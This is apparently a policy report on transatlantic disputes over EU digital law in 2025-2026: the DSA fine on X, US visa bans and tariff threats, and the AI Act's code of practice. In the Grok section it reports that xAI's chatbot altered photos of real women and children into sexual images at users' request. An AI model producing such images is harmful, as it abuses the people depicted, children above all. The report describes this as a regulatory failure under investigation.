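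The US visa restrictions seem to have been aimed first at Brazil rather than the EU. The project's entry *New visa restrictions announced on foreign officials accused of censoring protected expression* cites a New York Times report that the policy appeared to be aimed at Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court judge who had ordered US-based platforms to block users.

On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. It found three breaches:

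- X sold the blue checkmark, which had once meant that the company had verified who was behind an account. The Commission called this a deceptive design.
- X's public archive of the advertisements on its platform was not transparent enough.
- X did not give researchers adequate access to public data.

The Commission argued that X's checkmarks could expose users to scams and manipulation, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). None of the three findings required X to remove a post.

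The House Judiciary Committee nevertheless called the decision a secret "censorship order", as EDRi's *US pressure on the Digital Services Act in the Netherlands* records. The committee's staff saw the stated grounds as a pretext for punishing X for defending free speech. They had some reason for suspicion, because the Commission's investigation, which began in December 2023, also covered X's use of Community Notes (corrections written by users) instead of professional fact-checkers. But the fine does not cover Community Notes.

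The size of the fine is also inconclusive. The New York Times reported in April 2025 that it could exceed $1 billion, which the Commission denied. The eventual fine was about a seventh of that, but according to the committee's staff it was only slightly below the legal maximum of 6% of turnover.

The staff have a better point about data. They read the decision as requiring X to give researchers around the world access to data about Americans. If that reading is correct, the decision reaches beyond Europe, although it requires disclosure, not the removal of speech. Lorcán Price (2026) goes much further in *Can’t Run; Can’t Hide*, his testimony to the committee on behalf of ADF International, a conservative legal group. He describes a European project of "worldwide narrative control". A fine over checkmarks, an advertising archive and research data is weak evidence for a project on that scale.

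### The visa bans

Washington responded on 23 December 2025, 18 days after the fine, by barring five Europeans from the United States. Fortune (2025) named them as Breton; Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate; Clare Melford, a co-founder of the Global Disinformation Index; and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German digital rights organisation. Rubio accused them of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing "American viewpoints they oppose".

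Breton was the only former European commissioner among the five. The State Department relied on a provision that excludes foreigners whose entry could have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The department also said it might extend the list if others "do not reverse course", as TechRepublic's *US Imposes Visa Bans on Five Europeans* (2025) reported. That warning makes the bans a threat to serving officials as well as a punishment for past conduct.

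Breton called the ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). Fortune reported that Macron described the measures as "intimidation and coercion aimed at undermining European digital sovereignty" and that the German foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, called them "not acceptable".

The Commission condemned the bans, asked Washington for clarification and promised to "respond swiftly and decisively" if necessary, according to Van Campenhout (2025), in *EU says it strongly condemns U.S. visa ban on European individuals*. It did not say how, but Keystone-SDA's *EU Commission threatens USA over entry bans* mentioned one possibility, restricting cooperation with the United States in certain areas. There is no public sign that the Commission did so, and such retaliation would have damaged the EU's position as a would-be broker.

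The State Department also announced in 2025 that it would deny visas to people who had worked in content moderation, fact-checking, disinformation research and related jobs. Techdirt's *Rubio Wanted To Ban ‘Censors’ From Entering The US* (2026), a strong critique of the policy, points out that this could exclude a European whose work was to keep images of child sexual abuse off the internet.

On 14 July 2026 a federal court suspended the policy in a case brought by a coalition of technology researchers. The judge found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment by targeting research and advocacy on the basis of viewpoint, according to *Federal Court Suspends Trump Immigration Policy Targeting Technology Researchers* (2026) by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents the researchers. The order is temporary, and the two sides have since argued over its scope, as the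 institute's page on *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* shows. Breton may still be unable to enter the country.

### The dispute in 2026

In February 2026 Washington was preparing an online portal, freedom.gov, to help people get around European content restrictions. Human Rights Watch objected in *Trump's Selective War on Censorship* (2026) that the European rules are an attempt to make platforms responsible for illegal content and are "not an authoritarian speech regime".

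The Commission kept enforcing the DSA. In July it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram broke the law with addictive features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026). The same week, it approved X's plan for complying with the law, as MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reported. X was correcting the practices behind the fine but asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine itself.

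On 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case. Assistant Attorney General Brett Shumate accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach to try and control American engines of innovation" and of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". X operates in the EU, so he may have meant other parts of Musk's business.

The US government took its objection to the EU's General Court, which can examine the Commission's evidence and cancel the fine. This is a more conventional way to contest a regulator's decision than a visa ban, and it implicitly accepts the court's authority over the dispute. Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the Commission, said it was ready to defend its position. He did not expect the case to hurt the wider relationship, including the tariff talks. "Nothing will change because of a DSA case," he told reporters,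 according to Cook and Chan.

### Grok, where the DSA meets AI

Grok is a chatbot made by Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into X. In late 2025 and early 2026, it altered photographs of real people at X users' request, undressing women and children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose chief executive the US government had just barred.

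On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service in the EU (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It also widened its December 2023 investigation into how X recommends posts. Bellissens (2026) explains in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the legal basis is Articles 34 and 35. The House committee regards these articles as the core of the censorship regime.

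The case against X looks strong. The company had published three annual risk assessments, and Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok. One classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have included Grok in the assessments. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

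By 3 December 2026, ten months into the inquiry, the Commission had not reached a decision. That week an EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect, and Vergnolle asked whether Europe needed more rules or better enforcement of those it had. The Commission took two years to fine X over simpler matters, so ten months is not especially long for such an inquiry. But it is a long time for people whose images are circulating, and it may raise the suspicion that American pressure has slowed the case. Vergnolle describes that pressure as intense but does not show that it caused the delay.

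When the inquiry opened, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Probed by EU Over Grok’s Spread of Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) predicted it would draw more criticism from the White House. American officials have instead focused their public attacks on the fine. The House committee's second report came out eight days after the inquiry began. Its executive summary lists the fine and two newer EU initiatives as continuing threats but does not mention Grok.

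One likely reason is that the images are hard to defend as free speech. American law also forbids child sexual abuse material. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Washington and Brussels therefore agree on much of the substance, even if they disagree about who should police an American company.

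The inquiry also tests a method that the AI Act shares. Under both laws, a company must identify the dangers of its own product, and the Commission can then check the work. X's reports show how easily a company can leave out the system that turns out to matter. A developer could likewise leave out an AI agent that it uses only internally, and the damage might be much greater.

### What the bans mean for talks on AI risk

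Breton had been out of office for 15 months when Washington barred him, so the ban removed nobody from current negotiations. Its main effect is on his successors. Breton oversaw the drafting of the AI Act as well as the DSA, and the officials who now enforce the AI Act have to question American developers about their models. Washington has already shown that it will penalise individuals, and it could do the same to these officials if it decides that their questions are censorship too. Unlike a tariff, which falls on exporters, a visa ban could later prevent an official from attending a conference or taking a job in the United States.

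Brussels kept its access to Washington, since the two sides continued to negotiate over tariffs throughout 2026. The policy on content moderators and researchers could do more harm to working-level contacts. Talks on AI risk depend on technical specialists, and some who study AI misuse have backgrounds in the kinds of work the policy covers. The court's order has eased this problem for now.

The censorship dispute has also made it harder to get AI risk onto the agenda. The Commission's 2024 election guidelines asked platforms to limit the reach of AI-generated disinformation, which tied AI to the argument about speech. In November 2025 the House committee subpoenaed OpenAI for its communications with foreign governments about content moderation. An AI company may now hesitate to write frankly to Brussels, in case Congress publishes the correspondence.

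But the main American complaints are about speech, data and encryption. Ferguson named the DSA and two British laws, not the AI Act, and neither he nor Rubio objected to testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control. Brussels could take advantage of this if it kept such tests clearly separate from rules on content. The AI Act makes that difficult because its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, which an American critic can easily interpret as covering disinformation.

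Washington imposed these penalties over the treatment of American platforms and attached no condition about China, so they are weak evidence of how free Brussels is to deal with Beijing. They do show that Washington was getting on better with Beijing than with Brussels in the autumn of 2026. On the day the Justice Department announced its support for X, Trump held a state dinner for China's leader, Xi Jinping, and Musk attended.

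The Commission has been fairly reliable under this pressure. After the visa bans it opened the Grok inquiry, pursued Meta and prepared to defend the X fine in court. That record would give Beijing some reassurance that Brussels does not give way to threats, at least until the Commission decides the Grok case. But the bans affected five people and cost the European economy nothing, so they were a milder test than tariffs.

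## Tariff threats over European technology rules

The EU sold the United States more than €500 billion of goods in 2024. Since February 2025 the Trump administration has repeatedly threatened to put tariffs on those goods over European digital law. By early December 2026 there was no sign that it had imposed a new tariff for that reason. It had, however, refused to lower an existing 50% duty on European steel unless Brussels was more lenient in enforcing its digital rules, which cover services such as search engines and app stores.

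### How Section 301 works

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR), an office headed by Jamieson Greer, retaliate against foreign practices that burden American commerce. The USTR must in principle act if a country violates a trade agreement with the United States, and may act if a practice is "unreasonable" or "discriminatory". An unreasonable practice need not break any international rule, so the USTR could retaliate over the DMA without showing that the EU had broken a treaty.

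A case goes through four steps:

1. USTR opens an investigation, on a company's petition or on its own initiative. It publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and asks the foreign government for consultations.
2. It collects written comments and usually holds a hearing.
3. It decides whether the practice is "actionable", usually within 12 months.
4. If the practice is actionable, USTR can impose tariffs, or fees and restrictions on services. It can also settle for an agreement in which the other country changes the practice.

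The same office brings the case and decides it, so a finding under Section 301 is much weaker evidence of unfairness than a court judgment.

The procedure can be quick. USTR's *Section 301* chronology of the case against France's digital services tax dates the opening notice to 16 July 2019, the report to 2 December and the finding to 6 December. A digital services tax is a national tax on the revenue that large online companies earn in a country, whether or not they make a profit there, and France's rate is 3%. After the US threatened tariffs and the two governments held talks, France put off collecting the tax until 2021, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. The US later suspended its retaliation to allow time for international tax negotiations.

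Brazil had a worse outcome. In July 2025, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into Brazil's practices, including those on digital trade and electronic payments. It found them actionable in June 2026 and imposed a 25% tariff, with exemptions, the following month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026). Brussels therefore cannot assume that Washington's Section 301 threats are a bluff.

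### The memorandum and the trade deal of 2025

On 21 February 2025, ten days after Vance spoke in Paris, Trump signed a memorandum against what its title called "overseas extortion" of American companies. He directed USTR to consider reviving its old investigations of digital services taxes in Austria, France, Italy and Spain, as well as Britain and Turkey. He also ordered an inquiry into whether European or British practices pushed American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech. The White House's accompanying fact sheet said the DMA and the DSA would face scrutiny.

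The memorandum set no tariff. It combined a complaint about the DMA and the DSA with one about national taxes such as those in France and Italy. The two need different responses because the Commission enforces the DMA and the DSA but cannot repeal a member state's tax.

Trump and von der Leyen agreed on the outline of a trade deal at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. The United States capped its tariffs on most EU goods at 15%. The statement committed both sides to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", as quoted in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. The EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which European telecoms companies had wanted large online services to pay. Both sides also agreed not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions.

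The joint statement did not mention the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, and it left each side free to decide what "unjustified" meant. American officials later accused the EU of breaking its promise, while the Commission could answer that its laws were justified, so the promise did not cover them. South Korea made a firmer commitment in its deal with Washington, agreeing that American companies will not face discrimination in digital services policy (ITIF, 2026). ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies.

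Trump ended the ambiguity four days later, on 25 August, when he threatened additional tariffs and limits on American chip exports for countries that kept digital taxes, digital services laws or digital markets rules. He wrote that such measures "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". The chip threat is the most relevant to AI, because European developers depend on American processors, but Trump attached it to taxes and platform laws.

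### Google, steel and nine European companies

On 5 September 2025 Trump threatened the EU with a Section 301 case over a fine of about $3.5 billion on Google (Fortnam, 2025, *Trump threatens EU with Section 301 case over Google, Apple fines*). The Commission had fined Google for abuses in online advertising under the EU's general competition law, which is decades older than the DMA, so repealing the DMA would not have prevented the fine.

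Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Greer met EU trade ministers in Brussels on 24 November. Lutnick said the United States could reduce its duties on steel and aluminium only if the EU softened its digital rules (Corlin, *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*, 2025). He promised a "cool steel and aluminum" agreement in return. Teresa Ribera, the Commission vice-president in charge of competition, answered that "the European digital rulebook is not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

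Unlike the earlier threats, Lutnick's offer needed no investigation or hearing, because the steel tariff was already in force and Washington only had to leave it in place. It also set European steelmakers, who have much to gain from a deal, against regulators, who have nothing to gain. The Commission believed that making steel relief conditional on digital law violated the Turnberry truce, according to Steptoe's *The EU's Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*.

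In December, after the Commission fined X, Washington extended its threat from goods to services. Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025) reported on 15 December that Maroš Šefčovič, the EU trade commissioner, had told Bloomberg TV that "we are going to protect our tech sovereignty". The next day USTR warned on X that it could impose fees or restrictions on foreign services and would use "every tool at its disposal". It named nine companies that do business freely in the United States: Accenture, Amadeus, Capgemini, DHL, Mistral, Publicis, SAP, Siemens and Spotify. A Commission spokesperson replied that EU rules "apply equally and fairly to all companies", according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*.

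Mistral, a French company, is Europe's best-known developer of general-purpose AI models. USTR listed it as a European firm with American customers, along with a parcel service and a music app, and did not complain about Europe's regulation of AI. Even so, the list shows that Washington was willing to penalize a European AI company over a dispute about platforms. Bloomberg reported that the administration was preparing a Section 301 investigation, but there is no sign that it carried out the threat against the nine listed companies.

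### What the Supreme Court changed

Trump had imposed his broadest tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that gives presidents economic powers in a national emergency. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled those tariffs invalid. He replaced them with a 10% import tax under another provision, and that tax expired on 24 July.

The administration then turned to Section 301 to rebuild the tariffs it had lost. In March USTR opened two sets of investigations, into excess industrial capacity and forced labour, and both included the EU as a target. Davis Wright Tremaine's *USTR Launches Broad Section 301 Investigations* (2026) says officials "all but admitted" they were trying to reconstruct the old tariffs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected rates to return to their former level.

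The ruling gave Brussels months to bargain, because Trump could no longer answer a fine on an American company with an immediate emergency tariff. He first had to give notice, take comments and make a finding under Section 301. But Section 301 is a stronger legal basis for a tariff over digital law than an emergency statute, because Congress wrote it for complaints about unfair foreign practices.

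In April 2026 Washington was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to Greer, as quoted in ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). Šefčovič proposed a "digital dialogue" and said, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation, but we are ready to talk", according to Euronews (2026).

Greer described his own aim in similar terms that month. The Korea Times (2026) reported that he did not want an investigation "to have tariffs just for tariffs' sake" and preferred negotiated outcomes. As an example, he said that France had held off on a proposal to raise its digital services tax to 6%, and he claimed some of the credit. He may deserve it, but France could also have held off for domestic reasons.

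### The threats of summer 2026

The EU ratified its side of the trade deal in late June 2026. The next day Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from any EU country planning a new digital services tax, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. That is more than six times the deal's ceiling. The threat was awkward for the EU because its members negotiate on trade as one bloc but set most of their taxes separately. A government that wants such a tax has to consider whether its exporters can bear the tariff alone.

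*US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reports that 25 Republican lawmakers, seven of them members of the House trade subcommittee, wrote to Trump about the DMA on 21 July. They accused the EU of "economic extraction and regulatory coercion" and objected to a fine on Google that they expected that week. If talks did not "deliver quickly", they wanted Trump to use every available tool, including Section 301, and to make clear that the EU's access to the American market "is not guaranteed".

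Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million, about $1 billion. It found that Google had breached the DMA in two ways, by favouring its own services in search results and by preventing app developers from steering customers to offers outside its Play Store. "The best products should succeed because they're better," Ribera said. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, called the result "product degradation" and said the law forced the company to strip out features Europeans like, such as instant hotel prices. Both quotations come from *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026).

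Walker's complaint has some merit. A traveller who sees a hotel's price at the top of the search page is better off that day than one who must click through to a comparison site. The Commission argues that comparison sites will not survive for long if the search engine can always put its own answer first, and that travellers will then have fewer places to look.

Greer replied the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He said Google's fines added up to more than 2% of the EU's budget, a larger "contribution" than many member states make. He also attacked two other recent DMA decisions on Google's Android system and search engine, calling them "de facto forced technology transfer". He said Washington was trying to settle its concerns through dialogue, "but a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

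On 24 July Trump wrote that the United States was "not a 'PIGGYBANK' for Europe". He said an investigation under Section 301 would begin immediately, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". He has no power to reverse them, but Google can ask the EU's courts to annul the fine. It had recently lost a similar challenge to an earlier fine of about $4.5 billion over Android.

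### The investigation Trump announced

There is no public sign that USTR had formally opened that investigation by early December 2026. A presidential post does not start a case under Section 301. USTR's *Initiation of Section 301 Investigations of Digital Services Taxes* (2020), the notice that opened investigations into ten jurisdictions in June 2020, included a docket number and a deadline for comments. No similar announcement appears among USTR's press releases from 23 July to 11 August 2026. Its November releases deal with excess capacity, Brazil and labour disputes in Mexico, among other matters.

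A new investigation would take months, but Trump could turn to a dormant one from his first term into European digital services taxes, according to Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*. In March 2021 USTR ended its investigation of the EU as a whole, because the EU had not adopted such a tax, and continued with Austria, Italy and Spain, according to VATupdate. Findings about those countries' taxes would not show whether the Commission treated Google fairly under the DMA, so they would have been a poor basis for tariffs over the Google fine.

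In October 2026, Washington instead renewed its warning that it would not lower tariffs on European steel and other goods unless Brussels softened its enforcement of the DMA. The Commission passed the warning on to national governments, according to a Politico report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The steel tariff stood at 50% on 1 December, according to Euronews' *EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%* (2026).

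One plausible reason Washington did not open the investigation is that it gains more from the threat than from an actual case. An investigation has a timetable, invites objections from American importers and ends in a written finding that opponents can challenge in court. The administration also had other ways to tax European goods by then.

### Tariffs that have nothing to do with digital law

Two other Section 301 actions hit the EU in the second half of 2026, but neither was the retaliation that Trump promised.

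On 23 July, the day of the Google fine, USTR announced tariffs of at least 10% on goods from about 60 trading partners, including the EU, accusing them of failing to enforce bans on products of forced labour. The announcement came then because the temporary import tax expired the next day, and the investigation had begun in March. Ireland's ambassador in Washington, Geraldine Byrne Nason, said Europe had welcomed the decision as "good news" because it left rates mostly unchanged. Trump's announcement about Google a day later disappointed her.

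In late November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, meaning they could produce far more than their markets absorb. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods. The Commission rejected the accusation and insisted that Washington respect the agreed 15% ceiling, according to *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (Gaveas, 2026). The European Parliament had secured safeguards in the trade deal in case the United States broke its commitments.

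Neither action cites the DMA, the DSA or the AI Act, and repealing all three would not remove the legal grounds for either. The same is true of the American inquiry into the EU's carbon border tax that Euronews' *US probes EU carbon border tax over potential trade barriers* (2026) reported in October. These cases affect the digital dispute indirectly, because Brussels gains much less from a concession on one legal ground when Washington has several for taxing European goods. A Commission that weakened the DMA to escape tariffs could face the same tariffs over factories or carbon.

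### Does the DMA discriminate against American companies?

Six of the seven companies designated as gatekeepers under the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) are American or American-owned. The EU has imposed all of its large DMA fines on American companies. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million in April 2025, and later fined Google €890 million, for a total of €1.59 billion.

The Commission's defence is that the law counts size and ignores nationality. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests:

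- It has annual turnover of at least €7.5 billion in the EU, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and operates the same service in at least three member states.
- The service has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and at least 10,000 business users a year based there.
- It has reached those user numbers in each of the last three years.

American companies run most of the online services that Europeans use at that scale, so any law about the largest platforms would mostly apply to American companies. The Commission has also decided not to designate some of them, including X in October 2024. X had argued that businesses do not depend on it to reach customers.

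American critics reply that the choice of thresholds determines which companies the law covers. During the visit to Brussels in November 2025, the American side complained that thresholds often end up where "almost exclusively US companies are affected", Eunews (2025) reported. Andreas Schwab, who steered the law through the European Parliament, had told the Financial Times in 2021 that it should concentrate on the five biggest companies, perhaps with China's Alibaba as a sixth. He did not want to add a European company just to please President Biden. He was describing priorities, and the biggest companies were also the ones with the most power over other businesses, but his remark makes it hard to argue that nobody in Brussels thought about nationality.

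The 25 lawmakers asked why the Chinese marketplaces Temu and AliExpress had not been designated under the DMA. Foo explains that designation depends on the number of users in Europe. User numbers cannot be the whole explanation, because the Commission has designated both as very large platforms under the DSA, which also uses a threshold of 45 million. The DMA's other conditions are a more likely explanation. A marketplace whose sellers are mostly in China can have a huge number of European shoppers and still have fewer than 10,000 European business users, and Temu opened in Europe only in 2023. The business-user condition makes sense in a law meant to protect European businesses from platforms they depend on. But it also leaves out two of Amazon's fastest-growing Chinese competitors, and an American company can fairly question whether that makes European shopkeepers any safer.

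The lawmakers' point about cloud computing is stronger. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services even though they did not meet the numerical thresholds. The law allows this, but the Commission would be using its discretion, so it could not defend the designations as the result of counting users alone. The lawmakers were also right that European and Chinese competitors would not face the same duties.

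Fines are weaker evidence of bias than designations. The Google fine is large in absolute terms, but it was about a quarter of one percent of Alphabet's $403 billion revenue in the previous year, and the maximum for a first offence was about forty times higher. The Commission has imposed comparable fines on European companies under its general competition law. In 2017 it fined the Swedish truck maker Scania €880 million for taking part in a cartel, almost exactly what it fined Google nine years later.

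The "piggybank" charge has a small basis in fact, because fines that survive appeal go into the EU budget and reduce member states' contributions. But a regulator trying to raise money would hardly have asked for $1 billion when it could have asked for about $40 billion.

On balance, the DMA disproportionately affects American companies, and its drafters knew it would. There is little evidence that the Commission treats American gatekeepers worse than it would treat a European one, mainly because there is no European gatekeeper to compare. USTR would probably find against the EU anyway. In the French tax case, it based its finding on the tax's thresholds, which caught mostly American companies, and it could apply the same reasoning to the DMA.

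### What Brussels delayed, reduced or dropped

The clearest example of a delay over trade is the advertising fine of September 2025. Reuters reported that Ribera had planned to announce it at the start of the month and that the Commission held it back after Šefčovič objected, while the EU was waiting for Washington to cut its tariffs on European cars. The Commission imposed the fine a few days later, and there is no evidence that trade considerations changed the amount.

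The DMA case against Google is harder to judge. The Commission opened investigations of Apple, Meta and Google on the same day in March 2024. It fined Apple and Meta after 13 months and Google after 28. American pressure may explain some of the difference, but Google had also changed its search pages several times, and each change gave the Commission something new to assess.

The Commission dropped two plans for new charges on technology companies in 2025. It considered a digital levy but left it out of the new revenue sources it proposed for the EU budget in July, days before the Turnberry deal. It then promised not to adopt network usage fees. Neither charge had become law. Other governments gave up more, including Canada, which scrapped its digital services tax in June 2025, hours before it was due to take effect.

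The Commission did not amend the DMA or the DSA in exchange for tariff relief, and it fined Google in July 2026, two days after the lawmakers had warned against it. It did postpone some duties under the AI Act, partly because of pressure from European industry, but no tariff threat in this chronology named that Act. Steptoe lists the DMA and the DSA as the laws that concern Washington most. Washington came closest to AI when Greer condemned two DMA decisions alongside the fine. Both decisions concerned competition in AI, not whether models are dangerous. They came from proceedings the Commission had begun in January 2026, one to give rival AI services better access to Android's features and the other to make Google share search data with competitors, potentially including chatbot makers.

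### The four tests

The tariff dispute gave Brussels more access to Washington, but on terms a regulator cannot easily accept. The two sides talked at cabinet level throughout, and by Greer's account the threats led to their first real discussion of the DMA. But he made dialogue conditional on a "ceasefire", meaning that the Commission should stop taking decisions against American companies during the talks. If Washington applied the same condition to AI, Brussels would have to stop enforcing the AI Act while the two sides discussed it.

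AI risk was not on the agenda of these talks, as far as either side has reported. Trade ministries ran them, and they covered steel, cars, taxes and app stores. Washington kept the AI Act out of its tariff threats, which helps Brussels because the regulation of dangerous models has not yet become something to trade for lower aluminium tariffs. That could still change, because a fine on an American AI developer would look to Trump much like a fine on Google.

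In these disputes, Washington complained that Europe was too soft on China as a competitor. Trump said that digital rules spared Chinese companies. In August 2026 Washington accused Brussels of enabling China to evade tariffs, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026). Neither complaint was about diplomacy, and Washington did not threaten tariffs over talks with Beijing on AI. But an administration that suspects Brussels of helping China evade tariffs may not want Brussels to carry messages to China about AI.

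Brussels was more reliable under the threat of tariffs than its critics at home predicted. It kept its laws, even though that meant a 50% steel duty, and went ahead with the Google fine. China's state-run China Daily reported the Commission's answer to the June threats in *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026). Officials in Beijing will also have seen that the Commission held back a fine because it was waiting for a cut in car tariffs. They would have reason to expect Brussels to keep to a position it has written into law, but less reason to expect it to act on time when a trade deal is at stake.

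## The AI Act under American pressure

Washington kept the AI Act out of its tariff threats, but in April 2025 it asked Brussels to halt the law. Brussels instead published the code of practice that Washington opposed and began enforcing the duties on general-purpose models on the planned date. But it postponed the act's rules on high-risk systems, and people still disagree about whether that was a concession to Washington.

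### The American letter against the code

The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments about the draft code. Bertuzzi and Whitford (2025) reported in *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* that the Mission opposed adopting the code in its current form. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice*, the Mission called the code "excessively burdensome". PYMNTS reported that the Mission also wanted Brussels to pause the AI Act's rollout until it had addressed American objections, and that it offered the help of US technical experts.

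American businesses had made much the same complaint under President Biden. In December 2024, Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called the first draft "deeply flawed". They thought it went beyond the AI Act, burdened American companies disproportionately and put their intellectual property at risk. The Trump administration backed this complaint diplomatically.

The Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the final code and published it on 10 July, still before the duties took effect on 2 August. The delay came soon after the letter, but an AI Office official attributed it to requests to keep the consultation open for longer, according to *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025). The official also said that American companies remained "very proactive" and had not pulled back since the change of administration.

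### Who signed the code

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced about 26 signatories to the EU code of practice for AI developers, Euronews reported. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

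Google signed the code with reservations. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, the company said the final version was closer to Europe's economic goals than the first draft, but that the act and the code still risked slowing AI development in Europe.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had said in February 2025 that the company would not sign the draft as it stood. In July he said that the final code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act.

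Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security. It said the other parts were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Musk was already fighting the Commission over X and had no reason to do it a favour, so xAI's signature suggests that even a hostile American company could accept the part of the code that deals with AI risk.

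Bertuzzi reported that Washington had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies did face pressure to sign, since those that refuse have the same duties and less certainty about how to meet them, but Meta broke no law by refusing.

The best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, do not appear on the European Commission's list of signatories to the code. The act applies to them if they offer models in the EU, but Brussels cannot present the code to Beijing as one that Chinese companies have already accepted.

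### What the safety chapter asks of a developer

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the code, and about 1,000 participants commented on it. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it promises to do the following:

1. Write a safety framework that sets out how it will test its models and which levels of risk it will accept, and send the framework to the AI Office.
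2. Examine four dangers in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks.
3. Test the model and bring in independent evaluators. It may skip the outside evaluation if a similar model has already proved safe or if it cannot find anyone qualified.
4. Add safeguards if the risk is too high, and hold the model back or restrict it if they are not enough.
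5. Protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, against theft by outsiders and employees.
6. Give the AI Office a report on the model before releasing it in the EU.
7. Report serious incidents quickly. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

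The main weakness is that the developer decides, in the first step, how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that decision, but it relies heavily on information from the company. In November 2026, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked EU leaders for the capacity to check company claims, such as those about test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

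The chapter's scope was contentious in Europe too. In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they complained that the draft code made it "entirely voluntary" to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and insisted that they had never intended this. The final code does not include these risks among the four that developers must always examine, but developers must consider them when looking for other dangers.

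This narrowing has a diplomatic advantage. American officials who suspect that "systemic risk" means disinformation will find it harder to object to a list headed by weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, though "harmful manipulation" could still worry them.

### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would have postponed the rules on high-risk systems until technical standards were ready, but no later than December 2027 for most uses. Parliament and the member states replaced that timetable with fixed dates, so that further delays to the standards would not move the deadline.

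| Rules | Original date | Date after the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used on their own, such as software for screening job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
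| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

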